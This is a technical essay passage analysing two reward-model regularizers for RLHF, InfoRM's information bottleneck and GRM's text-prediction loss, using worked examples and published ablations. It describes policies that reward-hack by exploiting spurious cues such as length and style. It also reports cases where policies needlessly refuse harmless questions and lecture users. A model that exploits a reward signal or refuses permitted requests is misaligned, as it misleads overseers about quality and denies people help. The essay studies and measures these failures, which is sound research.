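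To see what invariance would add to a reward model, suppose the 80% cue comes from pooling two equally large groups of annotators. The cue matches the label 90% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, while quality matches it 75% of the time in both. The best weight on the cue is then ln 9 = 2.20 for the first group and ln(7/3) = 0.85 for the second, but the best weight on quality is 1.10 for both. An invariance constraint requires one predictor to be optimal in both groups, which rules out using the cue. InfoRM's loss has no such constraint. It treats all pairs alike, so it reflects only the cue's overall 80% match rate, not the difference between the groups. An invariance constraint wouldn't remove the cue either if both groups were equally biased toward it.

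The theorems apply to linear models and require strong assumptions. For classification, Ahuja and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee good performance if the features that determine the label can take values outside the training range. A policy optimized against the reward model may well produce responses whose features fall outside that range.

### The generalization bound assumes unchanged data

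Miao and colleagues also offer a theoretical bound on InfoRM's generalization error, the expected gap between its loss on new data and on its training data:

expected gap ≤ exp(−(L/2) log(1/η)) × √[(2σ²/n) log I(X;S)].

Here n is the number of training samples, σ describes how widely the loss varies, L is the effective number of layers that lose information, and η is a constant below 1. Less information in the latent vector gives a smaller bound, which seems to favor compression.

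The bound applies only to new data from the distribution that produced the training set, and policy training changes the distribution of responses. A model can also have a small gap while relying on the wrong features. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a scorer that uses only length has a loss of about 0.61 on both the training data and new pairs of the same kind, so its gap is zero. If a policy then learns to pad its answers until length is unrelated to quality, the scorer still assigns a 70% probability to the longer answer being better but is right only half the time. Its loss rises to 0.78, worse than the 0.69 for blind guessing.

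The formula is also a problem because it takes the logarithm of the mutual information. The bound is therefore zero when I(X;S) equals 1 and is not a real number when I(X;S) is smaller. Values near 1 matter because the information budget is only about 1.3 nats per pair at β = 0.1 with 25% label noise. Miao and colleagues refer readers to an earlier paper on odometry, the estimation of a moving device's path, for the proof, and they repeat the formula in their 2025 paper.

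### Shorter answers and fewer needless refusals

The direct evidence that InfoRM filters out spurious cues comes from the policies trained with it. Miao and colleagues measured average response length at different stages of reinforcement learning, on prompts from about a dozen datasets. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with a standard reward model. They note that annotators may favor detailed answers, and that detail, unlike mere length, is relevant to preference. They take the shorter responses as evidence that the bottleneck separates detail from length.

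They also report that InfoRM reduces excessive caution, meaning refusals of harmless requests, and give examples. One user asks about keeping a chinchilla as a pet, and another asks whether cars imported from Japan or South Korea are more valuable. In both cases the policy trained with the standard reward model refuses and lectures the user about ethics, while the policy trained with InfoRM answers the question.

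A simpler explanation for both results is that the InfoRM policies may have moved less from the model they started from. If optimization makes responses longer and more cautious, a policy that has changed less will show smaller increases in both, even if its reward model has the same biases.

The examples of caution also fit this explanation. Miao and colleagues show that a policy trained with the standard reward model and a KL penalty answers both questions, though the penalty only restrains the policy and removes nothing from the reward model. The length comparison covers only InfoRM and the standard reward model without a penalty, so it can't show whether a KL penalty would have shortened the responses as much.

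A result from the 2025 experiments supports this. When Miao and colleagues trained policies with InfoRM and added a penalty on responses whose latent vectors were far from those of the starting model's responses, the policies' responses became even shorter on both datasets tested. The reward model was the same, so the further drop in length came from restraining the policy. The caution problem also remained. They still found some reward hacking on prompts about avoiding harm, and with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, GPT-4 preferred the KL-penalized standard policy to the InfoRM policy on those prompts, by 37.8% to 29.7%, with the rest tied.

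A bottleneck could restrain a policy by shrinking the differences between scores. With a KL penalty in place, halving every reward difference has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL penalty, unless the training code rescales the rewards. InfoRM pulls its latent means toward zero, which could shrink the score differences. In the 2024 search over settings, the best setting (β = 0.1) also produced the policy that moved least in the latent space. This is only weak evidence that the policy was restrained, because a stronger bottleneck penalty can shrink distances in the latent space even if the responses change just as much.

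Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model would help separate the two explanations. It would also help to test the reward model directly, as Stiennon and colleagues did with edits that improved a summary while making it shorter.

An even cleaner test would be to plant a cue in the training data. An experimenter could add a fixed opening phrase to one response in each pair, picking the winner 80% of the time, and train a standard reward model and InfoRM on the result. They could then measure how much adding the phrase to new responses changes each model's score. If InfoRM filters by what people value, the phrase should not affect its score. The calculations above predict that InfoRM will still reward the phrase at β = 0.1, because the phrase takes one bit to store and carries 0.278 bits about the label. If the phrase marked the winner only 55% of the time, it would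 carry 0.007 bits, and the same bottleneck should drop it.

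## How does a language-modelling loss regularize a reward model?

GRM trains the reward model to predict text as well as score responses, using the same hidden states for both. If a change improves scoring but makes the hidden states worse for predicting text, the text-prediction loss rises and penalizes the change. Unlike InfoRM, which uses a bottleneck to restrict the information that reaches the reward head, GRM passes the hidden state to the reward head directly.

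### Two heads on one backbone

Yang and colleagues keep the language-model head that a standard reward model discards, and attach the reward head beside it. Training minimizes

loss = (1 − α) × L_reward + α × L_text,

where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, L_text is a text-generation loss computed from the language-model head's probabilities, and α sets the balance between them. The gradients of both terms flow into the shared backbone. At α = 0 this is ordinary reward-model training.

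GRM's default reward head has a linear layer with 1,024 outputs, a ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), and a second linear layer that produces the score. Yang and colleagues also tried a plain linear head. The standard reward models they compared against had linear heads, so the linear variant of GRM gives the closer comparison.

The text for the second task comes from the preference data, so GRM needs no extra data. After training, a developer can drop the language-model head, because the score doesn't depend on it.

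### How a random head can distort good features

The distortion argument behind GRM comes from research on image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing trains only a new linear head on the frozen backbone. They tested both on ten sets of images that differed from the training images, such as photographs for a classifier trained on sketches. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar images (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59.3% against 66.2%).

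The proposed explanation starts with the new head, whose initial weights are random or zero. Fine-tuning changes the head and the backbone together until the model fits the training examples. The backbone's features change most for inputs that resemble the training data, so the head learns to use features that unfamiliar inputs don't have.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, the pretrained feature is their sum, and the correct output is twice the sum. The feature doesn't need to change, and the head only has to learn to multiply it by 2. But the second number is zero in every training example.

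Linear probing learns the multiplier 2 and is right on every input. Full fine-tuning from a multiplier of 0 also changes the feature's weight on the first number, which starts at 1. With very small steps, training ends at a multiplier of 1.25 and a weight of 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model is right on the training examples. The weight on the second number never receives a gradient and stays at 1, so the fine-tuned model returns 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1).

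Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test inputs vary in directions absent from the training data, the fine-tuned network's error on those inputs stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. A worse initial head raises the bound.

This suggests training the head alone first and then fine-tuning everything, which adds little compute. In the example, the multiplier would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so the feature wouldn't change. On the image benchmarks, the two-step method reached 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than either step alone.

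On a dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, compared with about 0.001 for both under the two-step method. The familiar features moved more, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%, whereas in the linear theory features in directions absent from the training data don't move at all.

The evidence that the same thing happens in reward models is weak. Yang and colleagues compared a standard reward model with one with a frozen backbone, training both on 8,000 examples. They tested both on HHH-Alignment, a set of about 200 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The frozen model scored 68.8% and the standard one 65.1%, which fits the distortion hypothesis, but the gap is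 only about seven answers. On MT-Bench, a second set of unfamiliar preferences, the two models scored 67.6% and 67.7%. With 40,000 training examples, the standard model scored higher on both sets.

A trained backbone can beat a frozen one even if training partly distorts its features, because training also adapts them to the new task. Training the reward head before the backbone would help separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues don't include this baseline. GRM's reward head also still starts from random weights, the supposed cause of the distortion, and the text-generation loss only resists the changes that this head causes in the backbone.

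### From an adversary to a text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues also derive their loss from a worst-case argument, building on earlier work that used the same objective to improve preference training of language models. The reward model should fit the preference data, but it should also give a low reward to the policy that exploits it best. In symbols, training minimizes

L_reward + γ max over π of J(r, π),

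where γ sets the weight of the adversary and J is the KL-penalized reward from PPO, with π₀ as a fixed reference model:

J(r, π) = average reward of π's responses − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The policy that maximizes J has a known formula,

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them toward responses with high rewards, and a smaller β means a larger shift.

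Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) − β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] = β log Z(x).

The left side's average over the best policy's responses is the highest value J can reach. The right side doesn't depend on the response, so the left side has the same average under any distribution of responses.

Yang and colleagues use this freedom to introduce a "calibration policy", a fixed distribution of responses whose average reward is defined to be zero. Averaging the left side over these responses removes the reward and leaves

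max J = −β × average of [log π*(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)].

The reference model doesn't change during training, so only the first term matters. This term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the calibration policy's responses, and minimizing it makes them as probable as possible under π*. Yang and colleagues use the chosen responses in the preference data as the calibration policy, which gives an SFT loss on the chosen responses.

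Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under π₀, and β = 1. The chosen response has a reward of 0 and the other has −2. The best policy then picks the chosen response 88% of the time, and max J is −0.57. If the other response's reward falls to −3, the best policy picks the chosen response 95% of the time and max J falls to −0.64. When the average reward of the chosen responses is fixed at zero, the penalty lowers the rewards of everything else the reference model might write, which is a reasonable precaution against responses that are not in the reward model's training data.

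Without a fixed zero point, training could lower the objective indefinitely by shifting all the scores down, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers J by that constant but leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged.

The derivation doesn't determine which responses should have an average reward of zero. If Yang and colleagues had set the average reward of the rejected responses to zero, the same algebra would have produced a loss that imitates rejected responses. Using the reference model's own responses would have produced a penalty on the KL divergence between π₀ and π*, which discourages large reward differences of any kind. Imitating the chosen responses is sensible, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the adversary.

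Yang and colleagues also derive a second term by splitting the Bradley-Terry loss into two parts, with weights 1 − α and α, and rewriting the second part in terms of π*. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. As long as the reward determines π*, the DPO term is the original reward loss in different notation and adds no regularization.

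Computing π* exactly isn't feasible, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens. GRM therefore replaces π* with the probabilities from the language-model head. In the derivation, the reward completely determines π*, but in GRM the reward head and the language-model head share only a backbone. The trained loss therefore may not keep the derivation's protection against an adversary.

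### Three versions of the loss

Yang and colleagues tested three forms of the text-generation loss, all with β = 0.1. In the table, π is the probability that the language-model head gives to a whole response.

| Version | Text-generation loss | Needs a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]) | Yes |
| DPO without a reference | −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)]) | No |
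| SFT | −log σ(β log π(chosen)) | No |

The DPO version measures how far the language-model head has moved from the starting model in favor of the chosen response. At the start of training, the two give the same probabilities, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. Getting the starting model's probabilities takes extra memory and computation, so Yang and colleagues tried leaving them out.

Leaving the reference model's log probabilities out of the DPO loss makes it sensitive to length. If every token has a log probability of −1 nat and β is 0.1, the loss starts at about 5 for a pair with a 200-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected one. With the lengths swapped, it starts at about 0.007, and its gradient is about 150 times smaller. This version therefore regularizes the model mostly on pairs where the chosen response is longer.

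Both DPO versions depend only on a difference between the two responses, so their loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Only the SFT version directly trains the model to predict good text. It also requires the least computation. Yang and colleagues made it their default after it gave the best overall results with limited training data. They suggest that it may help more because it comes from the adversarial term, whereas the DPO loss is a rewritten reward loss.

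### How strong is the SFT term?

The default weight is α = 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear reward head. These numbers look tiny, but the SFT term uses the log probability of a whole response, which can be large. For a 200-token response at −1 nat per token,

log σ(0.1 × −200) = log σ(−20) ≈ −20.

The SFT loss is therefore about 20, and it contributes 0.2 when α = 0.01. A plain log-likelihood loss, −log π(chosen), would be 200 for the same response and contribute 0.2 at a weight of 0.001. For comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 for a model that gives both responses the same reward.

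The two forms also have almost the same gradient. When z is well below zero, log σ(z) is very close to z. A log probability can't be positive, so the gradient with respect to it lies between β/2 and β. GRM's default is therefore equivalent to a plain log-likelihood loss with a weight between 0.0005 and 0.001. At an average log probability of −1 nat per token, the weight is within 1% of 0.001 for any response of 50 tokens or more.

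An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this estimate. They replaced the SFT term with a plain log-likelihood loss and had to retune α. With 400,000 training examples, an α of 0.001 gave 80.2% on HHH-Alignment and 73.6% on MT-Bench, close to the default's 79.8% and 73.4%. An α of 0.005 gave 77.6% and 72.8%.

The contribution of 0.2 overstates how strongly the language-modelling loss constrains the hidden states, because no model can predict text perfectly and most of the 200 nats would remain whatever training did. The constraint depends on how much worse the predictions become. If learning to score responses makes text prediction worse by 0.1 nats per token, the penalty for a 200-token response rises by 0.02. That change still lowers the total loss if it reduces the Bradley-Terry loss by more than 0.02.

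The same damage per token adds 0.1 to the loss for a chosen response of 1,000 tokens but only 0.005 for one of 50, so long responses dominate the regularization. This assumes that the code sums the tokens' log probabilities, as the formula does. If it averaged them instead, the SFT term would be 200 times weaker for a 200-token response. We can't tell from the retuning experiment whether the code sums or averages, because the best weight for the plain loss would be similar either way.

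### Earlier models trained with a joint loss

Researchers added language-modelling losses to scoring models several years before GRM. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. They labelled each solution by whether it reached the correct answer, not by which of two responses someone preferred. But they used these verifiers much like reward models, for best-of-n sampling with 100 solutions per test problem.

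The verifier learned to estimate after each token whether the solution would turn out to be correct, and to predict the text of the original solutions in the dataset. Cobbe and colleagues added the two losses without weighting them and used equal amounts of data for each task by repeating the original solutions 100 times. They called the language-modelling loss "a strict improvement" over training the verifier only to judge correctness. They reasoned that understanding the language of solutions better should help a verifier tell good ones from bad ones.

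Their verifier took the language-model head's raw output for one reserved token and shifted and rescaled it with two learned numbers, so it had no new random layer to distort the backbone. This is some evidence that a language-modelling loss can help for reasons other than protection from a random head. It is weak because pretraining may have taught the model little about the reserved token, in which case the token's output weights could be nearly as arbitrary as a new head's.

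Askell and colleagues ran a more informative comparison. They wanted reward models that could learn from small preference datasets, so they first trained them on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. For the websites with voting, the better text in a pair was the one with more votes. They then fine-tuned the models on smaller datasets, including Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons. The loss in the first stage was

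λ × L_reward + μ × L_text,

where L_text trained the model to predict the whole of the better text, including the question or post that came before the answer. They compared four versions of the first stage:

- With no such training at all, the model went straight to the smaller dataset.
- Language modelling alone (λ = 0, μ = 1) gave about the same results as skipping the stage.
- The preference loss alone (λ = 1, μ = 0) helped when the smaller dataset had few examples, but with more examples it did worse than skipping the stage.
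- Both losses together (λ = 1, μ = 1) consistently did better than skipping the stage, and better than either loss alone.

The gain from the combination therefore can't come simply from more practice at predicting text. Askell and colleagues suggested that a model trained only on preferences tends to learn "trivial" features, such as text length or how often certain tokens appear, and that language modelling forces it to use more substantial ones. The argument that GRM prevents overfitting to spurious cues is similar. But Askell and colleagues measured only how well the models learned the next task, not which features they used, so distorted features could also explain why the preference loss alone transferred badly.

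The comparison also doesn't test the loss in the way GRM uses it. All four versions included language modelling in the second stage, with equal weights on the two losses. The results show that language modelling helped in the first stage, but not whether it would help a reward model trained in a single stage on preference data.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) includes the joint loss in its recipe for training reward models for PPO. The reward model has a linear head, and a second output layer the size of the vocabulary, on the same backbone, is used to compute the text loss. The log-likelihood of the preferred response has a plus sign in the formula, so minimizing the loss as printed would make preferred responses less probable. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, because Zheng and colleagues describe the term as a way to imitate those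 responses.

GRM with the SFT loss therefore combines the same two losses as these earlier reward models, but with different weights, an extra logistic function and a larger reward head. Yang and colleagues add the adversarial derivation and the DPO versions, and test the reward model directly on unfamiliar preferences, without the second round of fine-tuning that Askell and colleagues used.

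## What does the language-modelling loss actually constrain?

The penalty in GRM's derivation lowers scores that a policy could exploit, but in the trained model it acts on the backbone and does not restrict the scores the reward head can give. The failures GRM can prevent therefore differ from those the derivation implies.

### A penalty on scores becomes a penalty on the backbone

The derivation's policy π* is a function of the reward, so substituting its formula turns the SFT loss into an expression about scores:

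−β log π*(chosen|x) = β log Z(x) − r(x, chosen) + constant.

Minimizing this raises the chosen response's reward relative to β log Z(x), which is large when the reference model might write some response with a very high reward. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model writes one junk response once in a thousand samples. If the reward model gives the junk a reward of 10 and everything else 0, then π* writes the junk 96% of the time and β log Z(x) is 3.14. If the junk's reward falls to 5, those figures drop to 13% and 0.14. For any response other than the chosen one, the slope of β log Z(x) with respect to its reward is its probability under π*, so training pushes down hardest on the rewards that a policy would exploit most.

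This mechanism disappears when GRM replaces π* with the output of the language-model head. The SFT loss then depends on the backbone and the language-model head, but not on the reward head. For a given backbone, the SFT loss would be the same if the reward head gave the junk a score of 10 or 1,000, or scored everything by length.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge relaxing the link between reward and policy because calculating Z(x) takes too much computation. Estimating it from a few samples would also be unreliable. In the example, eight samples would miss the junk more than 99% of the time, and the estimated penalty would then be zero. They justify the separate head by arguing that sharing a backbone keeps some correlation between the two outputs and helps prevent feature distortion.

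In the earlier example of distortion, the model failed on (0, 1) because fine-tuning had raised the feature's weight on the first number from 1 to 1.60. Suppose a second output also depends on the feature and is correct only when that weight is 1. Training on both outputs would hold the weight near 1, so the multiplier would have to reach 2, and the answer for (0, 1) would be right. The text loss can protect features in this way even on inputs it never covers. The protection weakens if the language-model head adjusts to the changed feature.

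The text loss also constrains the hidden state that matters most only indirectly. Standard reward models compute the score from the hidden state at the end of the response. Each token's hidden state predicts the next token, but the last one predicts nothing that the SFT loss counts, so changing only that state would not change the loss. If GRM computes its score the same way, the text loss affects that state only because all positions share the same weights and the last token draws on the earlier ones.

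The language-modelling loss favors keeping information about length and style in the hidden states, because it helps predict the text. After three bullet points a fourth is more likely, and knowing how long an answer already is helps predict where it will end. The reward head can then use this information too.

### What GRM's ablations suggest

Yang and colleagues give two explanations for GRM's gains: the text loss limits feature distortion, and its adversarial origin helps prevent overfitting to spurious cues. Their ablations favor the first explanation but aren't conclusive.

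In the derivation, the DPO loss term adds no regularization. Yet with 400,000 training pairs, GRM with the DPO loss scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 73.4% for the standard reward model. With 40,000 pairs, the gain was only 1.3 points. The larger gain must come from something outside the derivation, such as the separate language-model head or GRM's larger reward head.

Two further experiments changed the extra loss. The first applied it to generic text from the web, books and scientific papers instead of the chosen responses, with as many samples as preference pairs. The second, which Yang and colleagues call positive regularization, dropped the text loss and directly encouraged high scores for chosen responses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

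| Extra loss | HHH-Alignment, 40K pairs | MT-Bench, 40K pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400K pairs | MT-Bench, 400K pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard reward model) | 70.3 | 69.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Positive regularization | 70.0 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 70.7 |
| Text loss on generic text | 74.5 | 72.9 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| Text loss on chosen responses (GRM) | 78.7 | 73.0 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Generic text gives at least nine tenths of GRM's gain in three of the four columns. It can't serve as the calibration policy, because it contains no responses to the prompts, let alone preferred ones. The adversarial argument therefore doesn't explain why generic text works, but preserving the backbone's features does.

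The exception is HHH-Alignment with 40,000 training pairs, where generic text gives only half the gain that preference data does. Yang and colleagues suggest that preference data may match the relevant prompts and responses better. This is plausible, but the difference is only eight or nine answers, and there is almost no difference on MT-Bench. A sharper test would be to train the language-model head on the rejected responses. They are the same kind of text as the chosen ones, so they should work nearly as well if the gain comes from preserving features.

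The weak results for positive regularization provide little evidence about the full penalty on the scores in the derivation, which is still untested. Positive regularization adds a multiple of −log σ(r(chosen)) to the reward loss but leaves out log Z(x), the part that lowers other responses' scores. Without log Z(x), a model can reduce the extra loss by adding a constant to every score. For example, if a chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, adding 10 to both cuts the extra loss from 0.26 to almost zero without changing the ranking.

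### Is distortion the whole explanation?

With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen backbone beat full fine-tuning on HHH-Alignment, and GRM did better than either, scoring 71.9% on HHH-Alignment and 69.8% on MT-Bench. This is roughly what the distortion hypothesis predicts, since GRM can adapt its backbone while keeping more of the pretrained features. But the frozen model and GRM both had nonlinear reward heads, while the fully fine-tuned model had a linear one, which could account for part of the difference.

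The pattern across dataset sizes is harder to explain by distortion alone. On HHH-Alignment, the frozen model went from 3.7 points ahead of the standard model with 8,000 pairs to 7.0 points behind with 400,000. GRM's lead over the standard model hardly changed, at 6.8 points with 8,000 pairs, 8.4 with 40,000 and 6.4 with 400,000. Distortion might still do harm in the largest runs but be hidden by the benefits of training the backbone on more data. But GRM raised accuracy on familiar data by 2.9 points with 8,000 pairs, which suggests it reduces ordinary overfitting as well.

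The standard model's backbone was also constrained, because these experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. LoRA restricts the form of the changes, while GRM's text loss penalizes changes that make text prediction worse.

A text loss that is too strong also hurts. Yang and colleagues found that α was GRM's most influential setting, and that both 0 and 0.1 gave worse accuracy on unfamiliar data than values in between. In the plain log-likelihood version trained on 40,000 pairs, raising α from 0.001 to 0.005 cut accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%, close to the standard model's 70.3%. Accuracy on MT-Bench rose slightly, from 72.0% to 72.8%.

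This is unsurprising given the size of the penalty. The change in the earlier example made text prediction worse by 0.1 nats per token, which adds 0.2 to the loss at α = 0.1 instead of 0.02. If labels are right 75% of the time, learning to score responses can lower the Bradley-Terry loss by only about 0.13, so the change would raise the total loss however useful it was for scoring, and training would not favor it.

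None of these ablations measures the hidden states. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved image features. Taking the same measurement on reward models trained with and without the text loss would test the distortion hypothesis directly.

### Style in GRM's hidden states and scores

Studies show that style can still mislead GRM's public models. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test, using correct and subtly incorrect responses that GPT-4o wrote to the same prompts. Each response has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. The Easy score covers pairs where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and the Hard score covers pairs where the incorrect one does. In the chat section, a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens, while a detailed incorrect one has more than 400.

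Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter GRM in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. It scored 86.7% on Easy and 45.7% on Hard; choosing at random would give 50%. They also searched more than a million neurons for ones whose activity at the last token tracked length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or word overlap with the prompt. A search that large will always find some candidates, so it is more useful to test what happens without them. Fixing the selected neurons at their median values raised the Hard score only to 47.6%, so they account for little of the problem.

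The same experiments contain evidence in GRM's favor. On RewardBench, an older benchmark, GRM was right 89.9% of the time when the better response was longer and 89.3% when it was shorter. FsfairX, a public reward model built on Llama 3, scored 95.1% and 77.9%. On RM-Bench, however, FsfairX scored 88.4% on Easy and 49.8% on Hard, close to GRM's scores. The results may differ because older benchmarks often pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, so quality differences are large enough to outweigh style. RM-Bench uses one model for both responses and makes the errors subtle. GRM and FsfairX also have different backbones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text loss.

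*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward heads use the hidden state in eight public models, including a 3-billion-parameter GRM. It compares good responses with "hacked" versions that have almost the same length and structure but one deliberate flaw, such as missing caveats in legal advice. For each of several kinds of flaw, it computes a direction by averaging the difference between the two hidden states over the pairs where a model preferred the hacked version. It then removes these directions from the reward head's weights without changing the backbone.

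On held-out pairs with the targeted flaws, the edit raised GRM's accuracy from 46.5% to 82.9%. On the Hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% for chat and from 26.2% to 47.1% for code, but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% for math. The team chose the strength of the edit partly by its effect on RM-Bench, so the RM-Bench gains are somewhat optimistic, but tuning one number is unlikely to explain a 32-point gain. GRM's hidden states already contained much of the information needed to pick the better response, but the reward head was weighting it badly, which the text loss has no direct way to correct.

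They also estimated a general style direction by comparing the hidden states of the longest and shortest good responses. Its cosine similarity with GRM's hacking directions averaged 0.46, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.40 across all eight models. Removing only the style direction from the reward head improved GRM's accuracy on the targeted pairs by 8.6 points, the largest gain among the eight models. GRM's reward head was therefore using style in a way that hurt its accuracy on these pairs. But without a matching model trained on the same data with no text loss, we can't tell whether GRM reduced the problem.

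### Preserving information and discarding it

InfoRM's bottleneck pushes in the opposite direction from GRM's text loss. Miao and colleagues want a latent vector that is compact as well as informative, so they penalize all the information it carries. GRM penalizes the backbone for losing information that helps predict text, and most of that information has nothing to do with preference. At one nat per token, a 200-token response contains 200 nats of information, while InfoRM's limit at β = 0.1 is 6.9 nats for a pair of responses.

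Both approaches can help because they act at different points. The text loss helps preserve the features in the backbone's hidden state, and the bottleneck limits which of them reach the score. The hidden state can therefore hold a lot of information while the latent vector computed from it is small.

InfoRM and GRM also each leave a problem that the other might reduce. InfoRM adds new layers with untrained weights and trains them together with the backbone, so the distortion argument applies to it as much as to a standard reward model. Its loss has no term that preserves pretrained features. GRM doesn't penalize a reward head for using accidental cues, such as the rare phrase in the earlier example. A strong bottleneck can remove such cues. Neither loss singles out a spurious cue that predicts the labels well.

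If the language-model head used the compressed vector instead of the hidden state, the two losses would conflict, because predicting text requires much of the detail that the bottleneck penalizes. Keeping the language-model head on the hidden state and putting the bottleneck only in front of the reward head avoids this conflict.

### A model that tries to do both

Nobody seems to have published a test of GRM's text loss combined with InfoRM's bottleneck. The closest published design is CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026). It splits the hidden state into two noisy latent vectors, both with KL penalties. The reward head uses only the first, which has 128 entries. The second has 512 entries and is meant to hold everything irrelevant to the reward, so an adversarial loss penalizes any preference information in it.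 A decoder is trained to reconstruct the hidden state from both vectors.

The reconstruction loss preserves information, but in a weaker sense than GRM's text loss. It keeps the latent vectors faithful to the backbone's current hidden states but doesn't tie those states to the pretrained ones. If fine-tuning has already damaged a feature, reconstruction won't restore it. The backbone also trains on this loss, so it can reduce the error by making its hidden states simpler.

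Reconstruction still helped. On math problems, removing it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70.1% to 68.5% on familiar data and from 85.6% to 83.1% on unfamiliar data. Removing both KL penalties lowered accuracy much more, to 60.4% and 74.6%, so compression mattered more than reconstruction in this design.

An InfoRM-style version with a single latent vector scored 66.1% and 82.5%. These figures match the separately reported InfoRM baseline on every math benchmark. That baseline used a KL weight of 0.1 and CausalRM used 0.001, so the comparison may reflect CausalRM's weaker penalty as well as its split into two vectors.

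The CausalRM experiments also include a planted-cue test similar to the one suggested earlier for InfoRM. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Accuracy on familiar prompts was lower than after training on clean data, by 11.4 points for a standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

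The phrase carries about 0.46 bits of information about the label, easily enough for an ideal bottleneck to keep this cue at β = 0.1. InfoRM's remaining drop fits that prediction, but its bottleneck weakened the cue more than the ideal calculation predicts. Removing the reconstruction loss from CausalRM lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on familiar prompts and 2.6 points on unfamiliar ones.

CausalRM's main comparisons don't include GRM, so they can't show whether preserving text prediction would work better than reconstructing the hidden state. A direct test would be to train four reward models with the same backbone and data: one with the text loss, one with the bottleneck, one with both and one with neither. All four would need the same reward head, apart from the bottleneck's noise and KL penalty, because GRM and InfoRM each changed the head as well as the loss.

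## Are the regularized models more accurate on unfamiliar data?

GRM is usually more accurate on unfamiliar data, most clearly when training data are scarce. The evidence for InfoRM is much weaker. Its 2024 accuracy test has only four results per model, and only one of the four differences is clearly larger than chance would produce.

### InfoRM gains on one test of four

Miao and colleagues trained a standard reward model and InfoRM on Anthropic-RLHF-HH, a large set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two models were almost equally accurate on familiar pairs from the same source. On helpfulness, the standard model scored 73.62% and InfoRM scored 73.72%. On harmlessness, they scored 72.26% and 72.65%.

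Accuracy also rose on two unfamiliar test sets. On AlpacaEval, which contains preferences between responses to general instructions, it rose from 65.38% to 66.63%. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, it rose from 40.63% to 46.87%. Most of these questions have more than two options, so a score below 50% can still be better than guessing.

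A test set is only a sample of the pairs a model might face, so some of each difference is luck. If a model is right with probability p, its measured accuracy on n pairs has a standard error of

√[p(1 − p)/n].

If two models make mistakes independently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gain of less than about twice that could easily be chance.

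InfoRM's differences on familiar data are far too small to distinguish from chance. Even with 10,000 test pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points. Miao and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets, but the AlpacaEval percentages match 523 and 533 correct answers out of 800. With 800 answers, the standard error is 2.4 points, twice the gain. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the gain there is about 51 questions, or 2.5 standard errors.

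The TruthfulQA result is therefore probably more than luck in the choice of questions. But the correct answer in TruthfulQA is the true one, not the one people preferred, so the result suggests that InfoRM is better at ranking true statements above popular errors. AlpacaEval more directly tests whether InfoRM generalizes human preferences, and the gain there was small. InfoRM's reward head also has more layers than the standard model's, which could explain part of either gain.

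In their 2025 paper, Miao and colleagues tested accuracy on more sets of unfamiliar data, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and HelpSteer. InfoRM again matched the standard model on familiar data and beat it on unfamiliar data.

### GRM on three preference sets

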